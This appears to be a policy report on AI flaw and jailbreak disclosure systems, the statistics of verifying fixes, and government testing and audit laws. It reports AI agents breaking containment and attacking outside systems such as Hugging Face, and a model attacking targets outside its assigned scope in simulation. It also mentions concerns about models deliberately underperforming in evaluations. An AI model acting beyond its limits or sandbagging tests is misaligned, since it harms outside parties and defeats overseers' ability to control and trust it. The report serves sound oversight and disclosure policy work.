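Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Here are six of them alongside FLARE-AI:

| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields / total | Process for sharing reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | 5 / 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
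| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | 6–9 / 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 4 / 7 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 / 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | No | 15 / 53 | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any flaw or incident in any system | Yes | 7 / 19 | No | Yes |
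| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any system | Yes | 6 / 17–30 | Yes | No |

Only three of the 12 existing systems accept anonymous reports, so people who fear a lawsuit may be deterred from reporting. Eight have some process for sharing reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first.

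The AI Incident Database mainly records harms reported in the news, so it will miss a flaw that a researcher found before it hurt anyone. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts flaws that have not yet caused harm, but it has no process for passing them to the companies that could fix them.

From June to August 2025, the team showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted detail, so most fields are optional. Security researchers also tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about confusing terms and about having to name a model when they did not know which one a product used, and the team made changes in response.

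These sessions tested whether people could complete the form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so the form may work less well for reporters elsewhere.

### One flaw in three developers' models

Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets models from companies A, B and C to give dangerous chemical instructions. She writes 40 requests that the models should refuse and tries each one five times on each model. Company A's model gives a dangerous answer in 60 of 200 attempts, B's in 24 and C's in 4.

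She fills in a FLARE-AI report on day 1. The flaw hasn't harmed anyone yet, but an attacker could use it, so the site classifies it as a vulnerability. She names all three models, gives the failure counts and sends the report to CERT/CC, which contacts the companies on day 3. Everyone agrees to publish on day 45.

Companies A and B reproduce the flaw within hours. Company C tries 20 times, sees no failures and concludes that its model is safe. But a model that fails 2% of the time will pass 20 tests in a row about two times in three. CERT/CC points out that the researcher saw 4 failures in 200 tests. Company C then runs 500 tests and finds 11 failures.

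By day 20, companies A and C have added filters and B has retrained its model. Each company also checks that its model still answers ordinary chemistry questions, because a model that refused all chemistry questions would pass the safety test but be useless to students. Company C then reports that its model has passed all 50 new tests and asks CERT/CC to close its part of the case.

### How many clean tests count as a fix

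Fifty clean tests prove very little here. Without any fix, company C's model would still have passed all 50 about 36% of the time.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see the model pass enough tests that a model with that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. For 50 tests, solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8%, so a model with no failures in 50 tests could still fail about 6% of the time.

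| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so ruling out failure rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A lower limit matters because attackers can try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 5.8%, someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 70% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, compared with about 2% at a failure rate of 0.1%.

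CERT/CC therefore asks all three companies to run 3,000 tests each. Models A and C pass them all. Company B's model fails twice, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.2%, so the company trains it further, and it passes a fresh set of 3,000. On day 45 CERT/CC publishes a note with the affected versions, the severity, and the failure rates before and after the fixes, but leaves out the wording of the requests.

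The arithmetic applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. Repeating the same 40 requests 75 times each would show little about a 41st that an attacker words differently, so the companies need to generate many variations. A test with no failures also applies only to the version they tested. When company B releases a new model five months later, it runs the saved tests again and gets 90 failures in 3,000 attempts, a rate of 3%. The flaw has returned, so the company reopens the case.

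### What developers accept now

A real researcher might not find three companies this cooperative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that in August OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes or had no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

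Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They therefore have direct experience of the problem and a stake in the solution. Google disagrees with their approach, arguing that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, and prefers that people use the feedback buttons in its products. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe an attack method through those buttons or to learn whether anyone had acted on a report.

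Companies are much more welcoming to people who find ordinary security bugs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes rewards for flaws in products such as ChatGPT. These programmes can work well. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code. They reported the weaknesses through the bounty programme, and OpenAI fixed them.

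OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for jailbreaks that produce information about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join these programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such terms may also stop a researcher from telling a second company whose model has the same weakness, which defeats the purpose of coordinated disclosure.

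Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking with Fable 5 is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created the programme because of government pressure over Fable 5, and they want the same terms for other dangers.

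The companies usually decide for themselves how serious a reported flaw is, often under rules they do not publish. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them. That would be a real incentive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it led any particular company to ignore a report.

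Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could help in a case like the three-company example, especially if the researcher had told only company A. But how much members use the agreement is not public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked them to disclose it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a report to one member normally reaches the others.

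### Flaws that reviewers find before release

None of these routes was designed for flaws in unreleased models. Bugs fixed before a software release rarely get CVE numbers either, because no customer has the faulty version. But a company's staff may already be using an AI model before its release, and the next model may have the same flaw.

The public record of such flaws consists mostly of what the developer chooses to put in its system card. For example, OpenAI listed only 10 of the 47 prompt-injection findings on GPT-5, so readers cannot tell which of the other 37 it fixed or whether any returned in GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have a detailed internal list, but outsiders cannot check it. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches OpenAI reported after their summer exercise.

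In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that organisations should track what red teams find, rank it by risk, reduce the danger and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Otherwise, they write, red teaming is only a performance. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2026 with a framework for tracking and reporting misalignment incidents, according to Rai. Such a framework may still miss a weakness that testers find before it causes an incident.

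A developer could give each finding a permanent number when a reviewer reports it, and store the finding with the tests that revealed it and the checkpoint that failed them. The developer would then run those tests on each later model before release. An embedded assessor could check the list of findings without making it public, and the developer could state in the system card how many remained open.

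Government plans so far do little to fill this gap. Mondaq (2026) describes draft legislation from May that would have the US Department of Defense track AI vulnerabilities, including those that arise in development and testing. The draft would cover only the department's own use of AI. A House bill from June would create a national database of AI flaws under the standards agency NIST, but the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes reporting to it as voluntary.

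### What to make public

A public list of flaws would help people who never see a private report. A hospital could stop using a model for a task it does badly, and a small developer could test its own model for the same weakness. Customers could compare how long companies take to fix flaws. In the Stanford article, Longpre recalls that software companies once did not want to hear about security bugs either, and credits public exposure with changing this.

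The list would also help attackers. A working jailbreak can be used as is, and it may work on models from companies that have not heard of it. Anthropic's severity scale therefore rates a jailbreak higher if the technique is already public, so publishing an unfixed jailbreak can make it more severe. The problem is worst for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

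Keeping a flaw secret protects less than it appears to when the flaw is easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research one of them worked on, simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful subjects in two of four frontier models. An attacker could have found these jailbreaks without seeing anyone's list. Secrecy also keeps customers from learning that the safeguards are weak, and it removes much of the pressure to improve them.

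How much to publish should therefore depend on what an attacker could gain. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly, the details help attackers little, and users who know about the flaw can protect themselves sooner. The finder could publish such a flaw quickly, even before a fix. For a jailbreak that helps with weapons, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, but would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. The version that the House Science Committee (2026) drafted in June lists norms for publishing flaws among its subjects, so the national database might eventually have a similar rule.

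Withholding the prompts prevents other researchers from checking that the fix works. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could keep the prompts, repeat the tests on each new version and publish only the failure rate.

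## Government testing and laws that require outside review

CERT/CC and private evaluators can press a company to fix a flaw but cannot order it to. A government can pass a law that requires outside review or sue a company that endangers the public. In 2026 the American and British governments still tested frontier models mainly by agreement with developers, while legislators wrote or considered laws to make some outside review compulsory.

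### American testing and the June order

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

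The May agreements let the government test models before release and assess them afterwards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions avoids the problem SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, which refused so often in some tests that too few answers were usable. Government testers can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which most private evaluators never see.

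On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. He had called off a signing in May because he worried the order would weaken America's lead over China. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the earlier version gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and that the White House cut this to 30. An even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

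Thirty days contain about 21 weekdays, close to the 20 business days that AEF-1 says an evaluation often needs. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company that offers the government only three days still counts as taking part.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which officials identify using a classified test of hacking ability. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models qualify. A model that can provide dangerous biological knowledge but has only ordinary hacking ability might therefore fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

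The White House finalised the testing framework by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could end up in training data. However, publishing the length of the tests and the rules for reporting their results would not help attackers, and outsiders need these details to compare the government's reviews with METR's or SecureBio's.

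Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre fired one director within days in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments. Its staff were also asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politics influence the findings. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence on its own. If the account is right, the government still shares its findings with companies but no longer with the public.

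The centre still publishes some guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for handling incidents that happen while a company trains or tests AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the agencies' new category of "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. They also defined a near miss, which matters because a company that records only completed break-ins would have little warning of the next one.

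The practices include independent external auditors, drills, and a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation. Companies should start or resume the work only when their leaders are satisfied with that assessment. This practice is voluntary and covers decisions such as OpenAI's restart of its evaluations on 7 July, a few days before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How voluntary the American reviews are

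CAISSI cannot block a release. The June order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and Prairie Public notes that regulation would have to come from Congress. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the order as a continuation of the voluntary commitments the Biden White House secured in 2023, now directed at cybersecurity and national security. Newsday quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who welcomed the policy but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

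According to Mondaq, participation in government testing could become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds. The government has powers outside the testing agreements. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued to overturn the label. In June the government also shut down access to Fable 5.

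These cases make the arrangement worse for both supporters and opponents of regulation. A company facing a licensing law could read the criteria and appeal a refusal, but Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence about Fable 5. Another clause lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

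### Two results from the UK AI Security Institute

The British institute also relies on developers to give it unreleased models, and no British law lets it stop a release. It has still published some of the most informative results from government testing.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. Finishing the whole attack is much stronger evidence that a model could attack a real network than solving separate puzzles, because the model has to remember what it has found and recover from its own mistakes. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. An attacker may not need a high rate, though. At 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. How far this applies to a real company depends on its defences,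 since staff who notice the first attempt may prevent the second.

Anthropic was already limiting access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so the British result supported that decision but does not seem to have caused it. Prairie Public and Mondaq connect the model's abilities with the June order in Washington, but neither separates the effect of the institute's test from that of Anthropic's announcement.

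The institute's September result came from an entirely simulated test, in which a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs. The Next Web reported that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. The simulation put nobody outside it at risk, unlike the institute's July runs on the live internet.

The customer version's filters should make it harder to use in this way, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would misbehave. The figure does suggest that Astra's training had not made it respect limits better than its predecessor did. A developer relying on filters to contain such a model would want to know how often the filters fail.

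UK AISI published the finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI had restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group because it had itself already rated them as critical. There appears to be no public evidence that the British test changed the release. If the institute had been able to require a response, OpenAI would have had to explain before the launch why a rate more than four times that of the previous model was acceptable.

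### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further than either country towards making outside evaluation a routine requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, large-scale hacking, and loss of human control. The rule that outsiders must do the testing is in the July 2025 code of practice, not the Act itself. Companies can choose to sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

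Under that chapter, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Evaluators qualify if they know the subject, have experience of testing models, and can keep confidential information secure. The code allows two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model that has already been through a suitable assessment.
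- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Where the duty applies, evaluators should have adequate access. Under the code, this can include access to the model's activations, the probabilities behind its answers, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can also include earlier test results, information about the training data, computing power, and help from engineers. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers.

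Most of this depends on what counts as adequate or appropriate. A company could argue that black-box access is enough to test a model's knowledge of virology, and an evaluator looking for deliberate underperformance could reasonably disagree. The European AI Office would have to decide whether the company had met its obligations.

The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator may also prove important, because so few organisations can do the work. A company planning to release a model on 1 June would have to start its public search in early April, since the search and the evaluation would each take 20 business days, or about eight weeks in total. If it started in May and found every evaluator busy, it should not qualify for the exception, because it had not looked early enough. But a regulator would need the company's records to establish when the search started.

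### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois's SB 315, the clearest audit requirement in the United States, will make large frontier developers commission an independent audit every year from 2028. Anthropic alone released several major models in 2026, so yearly audits would have to be combined with faster checks to catch problems in each model. The late start gives auditors time to hire and agree on methods, but several more generations of models will come out before the first required report.

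New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not require an outside audit, so the state could learn quickly that a company had broken its own framework but would usually have only the company's account of how good the framework was.

SB 813 is one of two California bills that deal with AI auditors. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek review without requiring it, but it would also have made a certificate valuable even if the review was lenient. Someone harmed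 by a badly checked model could have lost the chance of compensation, and Brundage and colleagues reject a similar bargain.

AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor. The register could help a small company avoid an unqualified auditor, and it would be more useful if other laws required audits.

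### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill called the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including publishing information about models, writing plans for severe risks, reporting serious safety incidents and submitting to independent audits.

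Government-licensed organisations, called verifiers, would review whether a company's measures adequately reduce catastrophic risk. They could choose and improve their own methods, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than tests written into a statute.

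Competition could also push standards down. If one verifier demands two months with a model and another demands two weeks, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. The bill tries to prevent this by threatening verifiers with the loss of their licence, but that works only if the government notices bad reviews before a disaster exposes them. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

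Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and verifiers are truly independent. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack supports the point about records. METR had only one transcript from June, so it could say little about how the behaviour began.

The main duties in these laws and bills are as follows:

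| Law or bill | Who is covered | What outsiders review | Who reviews | What is published | After an incident | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models; signing the code is optional | Each systemic risk of a new model, with two exceptions | Independent evaluators appointed by the developer | Summaries of risk frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
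| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 | Independent auditors hired by the developer | Summary of the audit | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No compulsory outside review | – | Framework for severe risks | Report within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Developers that seek certification | Whether the developer takes enough care | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | – | – | Loss of the certificate |
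| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Auditors' conduct | A state agency | Register of auditors | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Whether safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers | Information about models | Report of serious safety incidents | Verifiers can lose their licences |

The FRONTIER Act would also affect the state laws in the table. It began as part of a larger draft that would impose a three-year ban, which Congress could renew, on state rules about how companies build models. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). National rules would spare companies from preparing separate reports for each state. But if Congress replaced the Illinois audit with a weaker federal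 one, developers could face less scrutiny in 2028 than under present law.

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

### The White House Accord

The administration preferred a faster and looser arrangement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four kinds of control that each company should have:

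- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them

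The board committee adds to most of the arrangements METR has worked under, because an auditor would report to someone other than the managers responsible for a release. OpenAI already had such a committee.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intends its monitor to read one in every hundred agent transcripts, and it does, the monitor meets that standard even if reading 1% of transcripts is far too little to catch a dangerous agent. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

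The Accord also lets each company choose its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. One company could give METR months of access to training records, while another could pay a consulting firm to read its policies. Both could claim to have met the commitment, and neither would have to publish the result.

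Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it covers only those who signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Microsoft has its own testing agreement with the government, so a company that did not sign may still accept some review.

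On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that by the end of the month each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. They set 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for those controls. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

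These deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the standards are due, so an auditor hired in December would at first have little to measure the company against except its own unfinished rules.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on laws that do not mention AI. The state first claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The state also claims that the company's unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people.

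The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the flawed test environment. OpenAI's discovery of earlier containment failures in June supports that view. The company may answer that the agents' behaviour was new and that it changed its systems before restarting. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI also cites its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it published afterwards.

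International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint are OpenAI's own count, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. The complaint describes other intrusions, including one in June when OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites.

The state seeks a court order to change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the order and the claim on profits are likely to matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

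In a lawsuit, unlike in any review the company agreed to, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and its managers to answer questions under oath, as Kolter did in *Musk v. Altman*. The attorney general's office had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October.

The suit could also make companies less candid. Some of California's evidence comes from what OpenAI disclosed, including its count of incidents and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A developer that sees OpenAI lose in court may decide to count fewer incidents or invite fewer investigators. A duty to report would reduce this problem, because failing to report would also be a violation. The law could also protect companies that report promptly, as long as it did not excuse the carelessness that caused the incident.

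### The case for voluntary review

Voluntary review can start quickly. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the Accord's signatories promised to hire auditors within about three months. Illinois law, by contrast, gives companies until 2028. The difference matters because an evaluation can be out of date within weeks.

Companies that want to cooperate may also offer more than a legislature would require. No law in the table would give reviewers the access METR has at Anthropic. A company under a legal duty might give auditors only the access the law specifies and send every other request to its lawyers.

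Industry groups add that a gradual approach lets the government learn before it settles on rules. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, praised the June order as "voluntary and phased" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The alliance's members include major AI developers, so they benefit from lighter rules, but evaluators' experience gives the argument some support. If a 2024 law had made METR's time horizon the legal test for release, companies and officials would now be relying on a measurement that METR does not trust for the newest models.

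The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar difficulty with a plan OpenAI published in June that called for binding national rules. It argued that the plan's audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on prerequisites OpenAI had not stated, so legislators would have to put the steps in the right order. For example, a law requiring audits next year would achieve little if nobody had yet decided what auditors should check or who was qualified to check it.

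Mandatory review can also protect market leaders. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI supports mandatory testing for business reasons as well as safety, because large companies can afford reviews that smaller ones cannot, and the requirement might shut Chinese models that anyone can download out of the American market. The FRONTIER Act's sliding scale of duties would ease the burden on small developers, but not on a small company that built a frontier model and faced the same review as Google.

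### The case for compulsory review

Voluntary review works least well for the developers that most need it, because a careless company can decline, or withdraw when it dislikes the findings, as METR's spring exercise allowed. A law would cover these companies as well as the careful ones that choose to invite METR in. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that companies probably will not take strong enough measures unless governments step in.

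A legal duty would also put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage, because no rival could get ahead by skipping a test. This may be one reason some companies want binding rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits, although the company has not endorsed the whole bill.

Another reason to require outside review by law is to get the findings published. OpenAI could redact METR's report on its agents, and the government has not published its testing framework. A statute can list what a company must publish and let someone outside the company rule on exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions about AI's results instead of seeing evidence it can verify. That criticism applies equally to secret tests by governments and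 companies.

A law requiring outside review also needs an enforcer with enough skilled staff to recognise a poor review, since compulsory reviews can still be poor. CAISI would be an obvious candidate in the United States, but Head Topics puts its budget at $10 million a year, far less than its British counterpart receives. A single audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would cost a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

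The two approaches can also work together. Companies could test methods under voluntary agreements, and legislators could then require the ones that worked. The Accord allows for this, since it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits. He also said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor.
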